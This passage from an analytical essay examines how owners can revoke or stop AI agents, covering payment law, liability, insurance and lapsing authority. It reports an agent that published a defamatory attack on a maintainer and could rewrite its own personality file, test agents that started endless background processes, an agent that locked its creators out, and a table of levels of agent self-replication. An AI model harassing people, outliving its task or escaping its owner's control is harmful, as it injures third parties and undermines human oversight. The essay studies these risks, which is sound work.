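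A written *durable power* lets someone act for a person who has lost capacity, and DeMott notes that every US jurisdiction now permits one. The holder has to be a person, so a baker with an AI agent could give a relative a durable power that includes control of the agent. After the baker's death, control would normally pass to the executor, who may not know that the agent exists.

These rules depend on what the agent knows, so they fit software badly. A program could receive a message that its owner has died, but if the law treats it as only a tool, receiving that message has no legal effect. If a baker died, the agent might keep ordering flour, and it is unclear when those orders would bind the estate.

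Some powers survive even a clear revocation. One is a *power given as security*, which protects someone other than the person who grants it. For example, the café company might borrow money for espresso machines and give the lender power to sell them in the company's name if it misses its payments. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, the company can't revoke that power, and neither death nor incapacity ends it while the debt remains. Paying off the loan ends the power. If the lender uses an AI agent to sell the machines, the company might be able to block the agent's password, but it would have no right to do so.

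### What a bank must do when a consumer revokes

American consumers already have a form of revocation through their bank under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, including debit card payments. The rule covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the café company can't use it.

Suppose a coffee seller collects $30 from Dana's bank account every fourth Friday for a subscription. The eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* currently lets Dana stop a payment by notifying the bank at least three business days before it is due. To stop a Friday payment, she would normally have to call by Tuesday. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days, and if she doesn't send it, her spoken order lapses.

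Dana can also tell the bank that the seller no longer has her permission. The bank must then block all future payments for that debit and may not wait for the seller to stop collecting them, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary in *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* (2016). The payments stop, but Dana may still owe the seller the money under their contract. The right covers only payments that recur at substantially regular intervals, so it doesn't apply to an agent that shops whenever it sees a bargain.

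Another part of Regulation E covers people who share their card or password. Under the commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

Suppose Dana gives a shopping agent her debit card number. She withdraws its permission in the app on Monday but doesn't call the bank until Wednesday. The agent spends $300 on Tuesday and $200 on Thursday. If the rule applies to AI agents, Dana bears the $300 loss even though she had already revoked the agent's permission. The bank would normally bear the $200 loss, unless Dana benefited from the payment. If the agent bought groceries and she ate them, the payment would not count as unauthorised. This could be a common problem, because shopping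 agents usually have goods delivered to their owners.

Dana's position is still simpler than the café company's. She has to notify one bank, while the company may have to notify forty sellers. Her notice also takes effect once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not the right employee reads it (*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Consumer Compliance Outlook). The bank can't hold her liable for an unauthorised payment unless it told her beforehand whom to contact.

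It is unclear whether the rule on shared access covers AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads it as covering them, so that payments count as authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. One solution is to treat the company that supplies the agent as the person Dana gave her card to, in which case her call to the bank on Wednesday protects her. But if the agent is only Dana's tool, she made every payment herself. On a literal reading, none of them came from "a person other than the consumer", so her call would not make the later ones unauthorised. A court might well avoid such a harsh result, but the wording does not rule it out.

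Regulation Z caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. The cap does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, so the problem of the 12:10 order comes up here too. Goodwin notes that credit card users can also dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Card networks add their own protections, but an owner whose agent pays in cryptocurrency may have none of these.

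Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, payers can withdraw their consent to a series of payments, after which later payments in the series count as unauthorised. For a direct debit, the deadline is generally the end of the business day before the payment is due, which is later than the American deadline. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, reported in November 2026 that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by AI agents.

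### Contracts that join legal and technical revocation

Companies can settle some of these questions by contract. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which one revocation ends an agent's legal authority and disables its credentials.

A registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Contracts that software can read would set out what the agent may do, and a checkpoint called a *legal interlock* would check each action against them before allowing it. When the café company revoked its agent's authority, the system would send the revocation to the company's own interlock and those of its trading partners, and would also revoke the credentials of any sub-agents. A seller that had not yet received the revocation could keep relying on the agent's credential only until it expired.

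Blycha and colleagues accept that revocation alone leaves apparent authority in place. Their contracts would also require a seller to verify an agent's authority before dealing with it, and would treat a revocation as notice from the moment the system recorded it. If the café company revoked its agent's authority at noon and the record appeared 20 seconds later, a roaster that had signed such a contract could not charge the company for the order at 12:10. The contract could also divide the cost of any orders the agent placed during those 20 seconds, which timestamps would identify.

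The contracts may include a period for fixing a breach or giving notice, and the system would delay even an owner's revocation until that period ended. If the café company had agreed to 24 hours' notice, the agent could go on ordering until noon the next day. An employer can end Sam's actual authority at once, whatever they have agreed, and owners of AI agents should insist that their own instructions to stop also take effect at once. Notice periods make more sense when a trading partner wants to cut off the agent.

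The main objection is that a contract binds only those who sign it. If the roaster signs and the mill doesn't, recording the revocation does not give the mill notice, and the company may have to pay for flour that the agent orders at 12:10. Blycha and colleagues concede that a registry entry could give notice to outsiders only if legislation said so. The contracts also can't settle what the company owes to strangers whom the agent harms, which the next section covers.

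The technical cascade has a similar gap. A sub-agent that starts outside the approved software never receives a derived credential, so the cascade has none to invalidate. Participating sellers would refuse its orders, but others might accept them, so the benefit depends on how many companies join. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm the system prevents at different levels of participation, but had not yet published the results as of November 2026.

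The café company could get part of the legal benefit without new software by adding a clause to its agreement with each seller. Under the clause, an email to a named address would end the agent's authority as soon as it arrived. The company would have to negotiate the clause with all forty sellers and keep an up-to-date list of the addresses.

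## When the harm falls on other people

The café company can agree with its sellers on who pays for a late order, but it has no agreement with strangers. Suppose its agent earns a discount from one roaster by posting fake reviews of the other roasters in town. The café company saves money, and those roasters lose customers. Their loss is an *external harm*, a harm that falls on third parties instead of the owner.

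The argument's third premise is that the owner has reason to use the stop. Most owners would readily stop an agent that wastes their own money, but they may lose nothing, or even profit, when it harms other people. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes trading agents that learned to "pump and dump", which means buying a share to push up its price and then selling it to latecomers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, but an owner who found out would have had a financial reason to let them continue.

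### An agent worth $80 an hour

Suppose an agent earns its owner $100 an hour, costs the owner $20 an hour and does $300 an hour of harm to other people. Each hour it runs, the owner gains $80 but society as a whole loses $220. Stopping the agent at once would be better, but a purely selfish owner who never has to pay for the harm will leave it on.

The owner's decision changes if they expect to pay for enough of the harm. They stop if

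*share of the harm they expect to pay > (earnings − costs) ÷ harm to others*

In this example, the threshold is $80 ÷ $300, or about 27%. It rises with the agent's profits. If the agent earned $260 an hour, it would still do more harm than good, but its owner would stop it only if they expected to pay for more than 80% of the harm.

An owner can end up paying less than 27% of the harm, because victims have to find out who owns the agent, sue and win. Suppose they identify the owner half the time, sue in 60% of those cases and win 80% of the lawsuits. The owner then expects to pay 24% of the harm, or $72 an hour, and is still $8 an hour ahead. If 300 people lose a dollar each, hardly anyone will sue and the owner will pay close to nothing.

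Conscience can have the same effect as a lawsuit. An owner who would rather lose 27 cents than have a stranger lose a dollar would stop this agent without any legal threat, and plenty of people care about strangers at least that much. This is probably much of why premise 3 holds as often as it does. But harm to someone you never meet is easier to ignore, and people who delegate their dealings to an agent meet fewer of the people those dealings affect.

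### Owners who can't pay

Suppose the owner is certain to lose in court but has only $500. If the agent runs for ten hours, the owner makes $800 and other people lose $3,000. The court can order the owner to pay the full $3,000, but the owner can pay only $500 and still gains $300.

Lawyers and economists call such an owner *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to people's behaviour. Someone with $30,000, he points out, will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society as a whole is the one that minimises

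*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a person with assets of *y* who is indifferent to risk minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Any harm beyond the person's assets drops out of their calculation. They therefore take too little care, and they also take up risky activities that they ought to leave alone.

The limit on what an owner can pay especially distorts the decision about when to stop the agent. If the agent does $300 of harm an hour, the owner with $500 owes everything they have after an hour and 40 minutes. Each further hour earns them another $80 and adds nothing to what they will pay. An owner who finds out about the harm after two hours therefore has less reason to stop the agent than one who finds out after ten minutes.

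The owner makes the $300 profit only if the court can't take the agent's earnings. If it could take those too, the owner would end up with nothing and would have done better to stop. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also assumes that the court can't take gains, which is realistic when the gain is something other than money, such as the pleasure of driving somewhere. An owner might also have spent or hidden the earnings.

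The table shows the lowest chance of having to pay, by the owner's own estimate, that would make them give up the ten-hour run. It assumes that they pay either as much as they can or nothing.

| Owner's wealth | If a court can take the earnings | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 27% | 27% |
| $1,000 | 44% | 80% |
| $500 | 62% | The owner never stops |

A rich owner can also choose to be in the bottom row by setting up a company with $500 in its account to own the agent. Courts sometimes make shareholders pay a company's debts, but usually don't.

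### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, sent the project a small change to make its code faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. He gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about what followed. The project requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners, spending longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken. The developers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway.

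The agent researched Shambaugh and posted an 1,100-word attack on him to its own blog. It accused him of prejudice and attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition. According to Shambaugh, quoted in The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), it also used personal information from the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the attack in the matplotlib discussion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the episode to 11 February.

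Shambaugh found from the agent's public GitHub records that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. It apologised within the same 59 hours, but went on sending code to other projects and blogging about it. Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Nobody did for several days, and Willison (2026) wrote that it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying any attention.

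The attack did some damage. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally when the commenters had followed a link straight to its post. He spent hours that day writing a reply. He thought he was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers' websites.

The person who ran the agent, apparently also its owner, eventually came forward anonymously. They told Shambaugh they had set it up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They gave it little supervision, mostly in messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told them that someone had commented on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

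The agent's operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied, "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to shut it down. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which began, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and it was no longer active on GitHub by the time he published their account of events.

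They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its rules was "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

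Shambaugh gives his own odds on what happened:

- **75%:** the agent wrote the attack without anyone instructing it to or approving the text, either because the operator had given it a combative personality or because it had edited its own file.
- **20%:** the operator told it to write the attack, or saw it coming and approved.
- **5%:** a person wrote the attack and pretended to be an AI.

The agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, and in a style nothing like the operator's, which supports the first explanation. But the operator stayed anonymous, waited six days and had an obvious reason to play down their own part. Much of the story, including the messages, the motive and the claim not to have read the attack, depends on the operator's word. The GitHub records show when the agent acted but not what anyone told it, and Shambaugh accepts that the personality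 file could be made up.

The case counts against premise 3 on either of the first two explanations. If the agent acted alone, its operator heard about the reaction and could have stopped the agent, but sent only a five-word reminder about manners. The operator's account of this is fairly credible because it makes them look bad. If the operator ordered the attack, they had even less reason to stop the agent. The case has no bearing on the premise only if no agent was involved, which Shambaugh thinks is 5% likely.

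The Shambaugh incident also fits the model well. The operator's benefit was getting to watch an interesting experiment, which no court could have taken away. The harm fell on Shambaugh, and while the operator remained anonymous, they could expect to pay for almost none of it.

### Making owners liable

Under *strict liability*, the owner pays for the harm an agent causes even if the owner was careful. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, so they would win more often. If they won every lawsuit in the earlier example instead of 80%, the owner would expect to pay 30% of the harm, or $90 an hour, and would stop the agent. A modest change in the law can be enough when the owner is close to the threshold. But it would not change the decision of the owner with $500, who gains $300 even when certain to lose in court.

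A rule that makes people pay only if they were careless can work better for owners with few assets. Suppose an owner has $30,000, and their agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm. A monitoring program that costs $400 a year would cut the chance to 1%, saving other people $1,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying.

Under strict liability, the program would reduce the owner's expected payment only from $600 to $300, so they wouldn't spend $400 on it. Under a negligence rule that treats the program as part of reasonable care, buying it frees them from liability, so they would pay $400 to avoid an expected payment of $600. Shavell shows that this holds more generally, because care removes liability under a negligence rule but only makes it less likely under strict liability. The drawback is that victims of a careful owner get no compensation.

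Strict liability would also have suited the Rathbun case poorly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a person who sues for defamation in the US has to show fault as well as a false and damaging statement of fact, and the law presumes that an identifiable human made the statement. Mondaq's *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests that a Canadian court might find a person liable for the role they gave an agent, or for failing to add safeguards. An operator who wrote "respond how you want" might then have to justify that instruction.

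But Shambaugh had nobody to sue. The Register reports that GitHub lets people set up accounts for machines if they give a valid email address and accept responsibility for what the account does. It doesn't specify whether they have to answer complaints. The Register wrote to the agent's address but had no reply by the time it published. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people whom victims can't find from people who can't pay, whom earlier writers had often treated as one group. The distinction matters here because the operator may have been well able to pay.

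Heavier liability also gives owners more reason to hide. An owner who would otherwise have to stop the $80-an-hour agent would pay up to $80 an hour for a reliable way to stay anonymous. Arbel and colleagues expect owners in general, even those who mean no harm, to prefer untraceable agents, because any agent might create a liability. Rathbun's operator gave the agent separate accounts, which the operator said protected their own data, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

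Arbel and colleagues would require each agent to act through a new kind of company with identifiable human owners, and to prove with a digital certificate that it acts for that company. A site like GitHub could then refuse agents that had no certificate. This would deal with anonymity fairly well, but a company with only $500 still couldn't pay large damages. Their proposal partly covers this by allowing the human owners to be held responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. An owner who knows about the harm and has a working way to stop the agent usually can prevent it.

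Shavell considers two further measures. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive and suits only serious wrongs. The law can also make someone richer pay, such as the firm that supplies the agent. That firm would then want its own power to stop the agent, so this measure gives little support to the view that only the owner should have that power.

### Insurance

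Owners who can't pay for the harm are unlikely to insure against it voluntarily, but the law could require them to. Full cover for the agent with a 2% chance of doing $100,000 of harm would cost about $2,000 a year, but an uninsured owner with $30,000 expects to lose only $600. The other $1,400 would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that insurance has to be compulsory for such owners. It cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms with too few assets behave as the theory predicts, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

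Whether liability insurance would make owners more careful depends on whether insurers can see the precautions owners take. An owner will buy a $400 monitoring program if the insurer knows about it and reduces the premium by $1,000. If the insurer can't tell whether the owner has the program, the premium is the same either way, so the owner saves the $400. Shavell finds that fully insured people take no care at all when their insurers can't observe it, whereas uninsured people would usually take some because they could lose their own assets.

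The same applies to the decision to stop. If the owner with $500 has a policy that pays for all $3,000 of harm, they keep the whole $800 from the ten-hour run and no longer risk their $500, so they have even less reason to stop than before. A policy that made the owner pay 30% of each hour's harm would turn each hour's $80 profit into a $10 loss. Insurers also usually refuse to pay for deliberate harm. That would restore some of the owner's incentive to stop if the insurer could prove that the owner knew about the harm, but victims could then collect only what the owner had.

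Most insurers currently know little about the agent risks they cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that cover AI agents without pricing in the risk. Insurers can't use the premiums on these policies to reward owners for watching or stopping their agents. In surveys the paper cites, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

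Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents regularly and eventually get usage data from the companies that supply the models. They think policies covering billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, although Trout works for an AI underwriting company and has an interest in saying so. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to price policies from a record of an agent's behaviour. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone will encourage carelessness unless liability also depends on precautions such as checking that the agent stays within its limits.

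For a business like the café company, compulsory insurance with good monitoring would support premise 3. It would probably have done little about MJ Rathbun, because an anonymous hobbyist can ignore the requirement unless a site like GitHub asks for proof of insurance before opening an account.

### Deposits and reputation

A deposit can work even when nobody knows who the owner is. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents deposit cryptocurrency that can help pay for any damage they do. It also proposes holding the people behind agents responsible at first and relying more on insurance and deposits later.

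To deter a selfish owner from the ten-hour run, the deposit has to be more than $800 if they are sure to lose it, or more than $1,600 if the chance of losing it is 50%. The owner with $500 can't afford either, so the requirement keeps their agent from running. That is a good result here, but the same requirement would also stop a student who can't afford the deposit from running a harmless agent that corrects spelling mistakes. Shavell finds that the best minimum level of assets is always lower than the possible harm, because a higher one would exclude too many people whose activities are worthwhile. He also finds that requiring assets can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't see how careful people are.

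How the owner loses the deposit also matters. If they lose all of it after the first harmful hour, they have no reason to stop in the second. Taking $100 for each hour of harm would make every further hour a $20 loss until the deposit ran out.

GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its blog, so it could have held a deposit and kept part of it for each day the attack stayed up. This might at least have made the operator look at what the agent had written. But somebody would have to decide which posts deserve a penalty, and a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. People could also make false complaints to make a rival lose its deposit.

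Relying on reputation costs less, and it already restrains many owners. If the cafés' agent cheats one roaster and the other sellers hear about it, they may raise their prices or stop dealing with the company. In the model, the owner stops the agent if a ten-hour run would cost them more than $800 in future profits. A company that wants to trade with the same forty sellers for years could easily lose that much.

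Reputational pressure worked in one part of the Rathbun affair. The technology site Ars Technica published a story about the affair with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to blame, and within days the site retracted the story and the reporter apologised. The agent's operator was under no such pressure because nobody could identify them. Shambaugh draws the same contrast and calls for rules that let people trace an agent to its operator. Even with such rules, reputational pressure would have little effect on someone who runs one experiment under their own name and doesn't care what programmers think of them.

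### Harms that no single owner causes

In the cases so far, the owner could prevent the harm by stopping one agent. Some harms come from many agents at once, and then an owner may have no reason to stop their own agent, even if they care about other people as much as themselves.

Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent that checks a clinic's website every second for a cancelled appointment. The site can handle only 600 requests a second, so it fails, and other patients can't book at all. The failure costs those patients $150,000 an hour in total, and each agent is worth $80 an hour to its owner. If one owner stops their agent, they lose $80 an hour and help nobody, because the site still gets 999 requests a second and fails. If 400 owners stopped, the site would work again, saving the other patients $150,000 an hour at a total cost to the owners of $32,000 an hour.

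Ordinary liability has trouble with this case because each owner can truthfully say that the site would have failed even without their agent. A court could instead charge every owner an equal share of the harm, $150 an hour, which would give them reason to stop because it is more than the $80 an hour each would lose by stopping. But they might all stop together when 400 would have been enough, and the other 600 would lose a total of $48,000 an hour unnecessarily. The clinic would also have to identify 1,000 owners and show that each of their agents took part.

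Other harms are small individually but add up. Open-source maintainers already spend a lot of time on poor submissions written with AI. Nobody will sue over one that takes 20 minutes to review, but 300 of those a month would take 100 hours. The Register reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, ended its payments for reports of security bugs to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Stenberg thought people were forwarding AI output, not that agents were acting alone, but the incentives are the same, since each sender might earn a reward and loses almost nothing if the report is worthless. A small deposit for each submission could work well here, because every sender it deterred would save the maintainers some time.

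Agents are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, because so many of them run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of over 80% for the three largest providers' combined share of deployments, and warn that a fault in one provider's model could cause losses for thousands of insured companies at once. They advise insurers to exclude such losses for now, because insurers can't yet cover them safely. If insurers do, insurance will give owners little reason to prevent some of the largest harms.

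Owners may not be able to tell that their agents are contributing to harm. If a false report of a milk shortage led 1,000 cafés' agents to each order an extra week's supply, each owner would see only one order, which would look sensible. The hospitals and schools that ran out of milk as a result couldn't stop any of the agents.

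## Owners who are absent, compromised or complicit

Liability, insurance and deposits all give an owner reasons to stop a harmful agent. They achieve little if the owner has died, or if a thief has the owner's password. The argument's fourth premise is that the person holding the stop is present and really is the owner. An owner's stop can fail under three conditions:

- An owner is *absent* if nobody entitled to stop the agent will do so in time, because they are dead, out of reach or unaware that it is still running.
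- An owner is *compromised* if somebody with no right to it controls the agent, the account that can stop it, or both.
- An owner is *complicit* if they know what harm the agent is doing, or avoid finding out, and leave it running although they could stop it.

Suppose the cafés' agent starts making hundreds of fake bookings at a rival café. If the owner is absent, the stop works but nobody uses it. If an intruder has taken over the company's account, the intruder controls the stop, and the company's own stop button may no longer work. If the company is complicit, it has a working stop but chooses not to use it. Complicity breaks premise 3, that the owner has reason to act, rather than premise 4, but it belongs in this section because the rival café can't tell it from absence or a break-in.

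Whether an owner is effectively absent depends on how often their agent acts as well as how long they are away. Someone on a nine-hour flight is hardly absent if their agent orders milk once a week, but an agent that buys a $40 advertising slot every five seconds could spend $259,200 during the same flight.

### Agents that nobody is minding

An agent can keep running after its owner dies. A baker's agent, for example, will go on ordering flour for as long as its server runs, its card works and the mill accepts its orders. This usually ends eventually, because the family has the bank freeze the account, the card expires or the hosting company stops getting paid. But none of these is a response to what the agent is doing, and any of them could come months late.

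The baker's executor may have the right to stop the agent but no practical way to do it. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), a report for the OpenID Foundation, examines what happens to people's online accounts after death. The report finds no interoperable standards for verifying a death or transferring digital authority, according to Horton (2026) in *OpenID Foundation warns 'death verification' is identity's biggest unsolved problem*. The OpenID Foundation's *Why digital estates need standards, and why we need them now* (2026) says that platforms have built their own solutions, which don't work together. An executor with a death certificate may therefore have to persuade the bank, the mill and the agent's supplier one at a time.

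Companies lose track of agents when the employees who set them up leave. A café manager, for example, might set up an agent to book pitches at festivals and then take another job. If the agent runs under the manager's own account, deleting that account may stop the agent or may leave it running on credentials that nobody else knows about. South advises companies to plan for transfers of ownership and to avoid tying an agent's management to a single user.

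Agents can also start long-running work that their owners never asked for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts, file storage and a shared chat server. Some also had administrator rights on the virtual machines that hosted them. When a researcher asked one agent to keep an eye on a file, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, which they did for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), so an owner watching the bill would have had little reason to investigate.

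There seems to be no good count of agents still running without an owner. The nearest evidence comes from public registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a system that gives agents identities on blockchains. By 13 May 2026, less than four months after its launch, people had registered about 173,000 agents on three chains. Only roughly 7% of these had a valid registration file and at least one working address where others could reach the agent (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base).

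Most of the other 93% are placeholders that probably never did anything, and an agent can run without a working address in a registry, so these entries can't all be counted as abandoned agents. The study shows that a registration is very weak evidence that an agent exists, let alone that anyone is overseeing it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners. That averages about 88 agents per owner. Some of the agents may be fake identities, and an owner of 88 agents isn't necessarily absent, but nobody could pay much attention to each one. The framework also warns that agents a company believes it has decommissioned could go on copying themselves and acting in its name. It presents this as a risk with highly capable agents, not as something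 companies commonly report.

### Owners who lock themselves out

Some people make themselves absent on purpose. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet. Its creators wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts, so they ran it inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program running inside, so outsiders can check that it matches the published code.

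The creators first gave the program the logins for an email account and the Twitter account. It replaced both passwords with new ones it generated inside the sealed environment. It then removed the phone number and connected apps from the Twitter account and ended every open session. The new passwords and the wallet's private key never left the environment. After that, no person could post as the agent, delete its posts or spend its money.

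TEE_HEE's creators had given up control over what the agent did, but they could still stop it. It ran on one machine, which they could unplug, and after seven days the program revealed the account passwords to its administrator. It also depended on an outside company, OpenRouter, to pass its requests to a language model.

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed eight people with experience of deploying such agents and found that the main reason for wanting less control was trust. People who deposit money with an agent worry that its creator will take the money or secretly change how the agent trades, and a creator who can't reach the keys can't do either. The motive is reasonable, because an owner's control can itself be a danger to other people. Eight interviews are too few to show how common it is, though. Depositors also lose someone who could step in when the agent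 makes a mistake.

A wallet alone doesn't put an agent out of reach. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval, but that its operator can still shut down the servers and models it relies on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence that make the difference clearer:

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
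|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools that its owner pays for | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the computer that hosts it |
| 3 | Copy itself to new computers | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also rewrite its own code and strategy | No single organisation can |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating costs. If it costs $10 a day to run, earns $9 and has $300 in its wallet, it will run out of money after 300 days. If it earns $11, lack of money will never stop it. Hu and Fangting (2026) note in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that anybody can revive a bankrupt blockchain agent, even decades later, by topping up its wallet.

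In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought the main obstacle for agents was that they could not reliably earn enough to support themselves. They cited tests in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since those tests, so this obstacle is now weaker. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) adds that companies already sell language model output for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can buy the output it needs to run.

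That work cites Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue digital tokens and breed new agents, as a case where no human could intervene to stop the agents. But one of the developers Hu and colleagues interviewed had added an automatic kill switch. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running that agent. The switch is useful because it works without an owner, but it responds to the token's price rather than to harm. An agent whose fraud raised its token's price would keep running.

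Another interviewee said that most of these agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to other companies' software. For now, then, outsiders can usually stop an agent whose owner is absent, but nobody else can unless the owner made arrangements beforehand.

### Authority that lapses unless renewed

The best arrangement is probably for an agent's authority to lapse unless the owner renews it. Short-lived mandates and tokens already expire, but an agent that works for years needs authority that lasts longer. The baker could confirm once a week that the flour agent should continue, with each confirmation valid for 30 days. If the baker dies or forgets about the agent, its authority ends 30 days after the last confirmation, without anyone having to notice the absence, find the stop control or prove a death.

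The baker has to choose how long each renewal lasts, and the choice involves a simple trade-off:

*longest run without an owner = time between renewals + longest absence the agent tolerates*

For an owner who normally renews every seven days, this gives:

| Each renewal lasts | Absence that never stops the agent | Longest run after the owner's death |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1 day | 8 days |
| 30 days | 23 days | 30 days |
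| 90 days | 83 days | 90 days |

Each day added to the renewal period to allow for an owner's illness also lets the agent run a day longer after its owner has died. With 30-day renewals, a baker who spends six weeks in hospital will return to find that the agent has stopped and the shop has no flour. Most lapses could easily be of this kind. If owners are ill or offline for that long five times as often as they die or vanish, five out of every six lapses will stop an agent whose owner is coming back.

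A lapse does little harm if the agent only looks for cheap flights, but it could be dangerous if the agent orders somebody's medicine. Owners can limit the harm by ending the authority in stages. After 30 days without a renewal, the flour agent might lose the power to place larger orders than usual, and after 60 days the power to order at all. The baker could also name a deputy, such as the shop's assistant, to renew on the baker's behalf. This would prevent most of the false alarms, but a thief could then impersonate the deputy as well as the baker.

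The agent must not be able to renew its own authority. If the renewal request arrives by email, and the agent reads the baker's email, it may click the approval link itself. South describes a standard called CIBA that would work better. It sends an approval request to the owner's device, and the agent can do other work while it waits. For renewals, the system would have to treat no reply as a refusal.

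Even a genuine renewal shows only that somebody had the phone and tapped "yes". South warns that people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex. An owner with 88 agents, each needing a weekly renewal, would soon stop reading the requests and might keep renewing an agent whose purpose they had forgotten.

Somebody also has to enforce the expiry of an agent's authority. The mill has to refuse an expired mandate, or the bank has to decline the card. An agent that holds its own money and buys its own computing power can carry on without a mandate, unless its creator built the limit into its wallet at the start. An owner who forgets about agents will probably also forget to set an expiry date. The companies that supply agents could solve this by making authority expire by default and letting owners choose a longer period.

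An alternative is to pass the agent to a new owner. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, a community votes on a new owner.

They then describe ways to attack their own design. A thief could fake an owner's death and inherit the agent while the owner is still alive. To prevent this, they would require several independent witnesses, who stand to lose a deposit, and a waiting period in which the owner can prove they are alive. They also fear that automatic inheritance would reward someone for killing the owner. In the final attack, an agent invents a human owner, forges the paperwork, and in effect inherits itself.

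It is a thought experiment, but the first of these problems would arise in any system that hands over control when someone dies. Lapsing authority avoids that problem, because nobody gains an agent by faking a death or waiting for one. Its own, smaller weakness is that an attacker who can block the owner's renewals can stop the agent.

### Intruders

An intruder can take over an agent without access to its owner's account by getting the agent to follow the intruder's instructions. The owner can still stop the agent in that case, but has to notice the takeover in time. Premise 4 fails if the intruder also controls the stop mechanism or can impersonate the owner.

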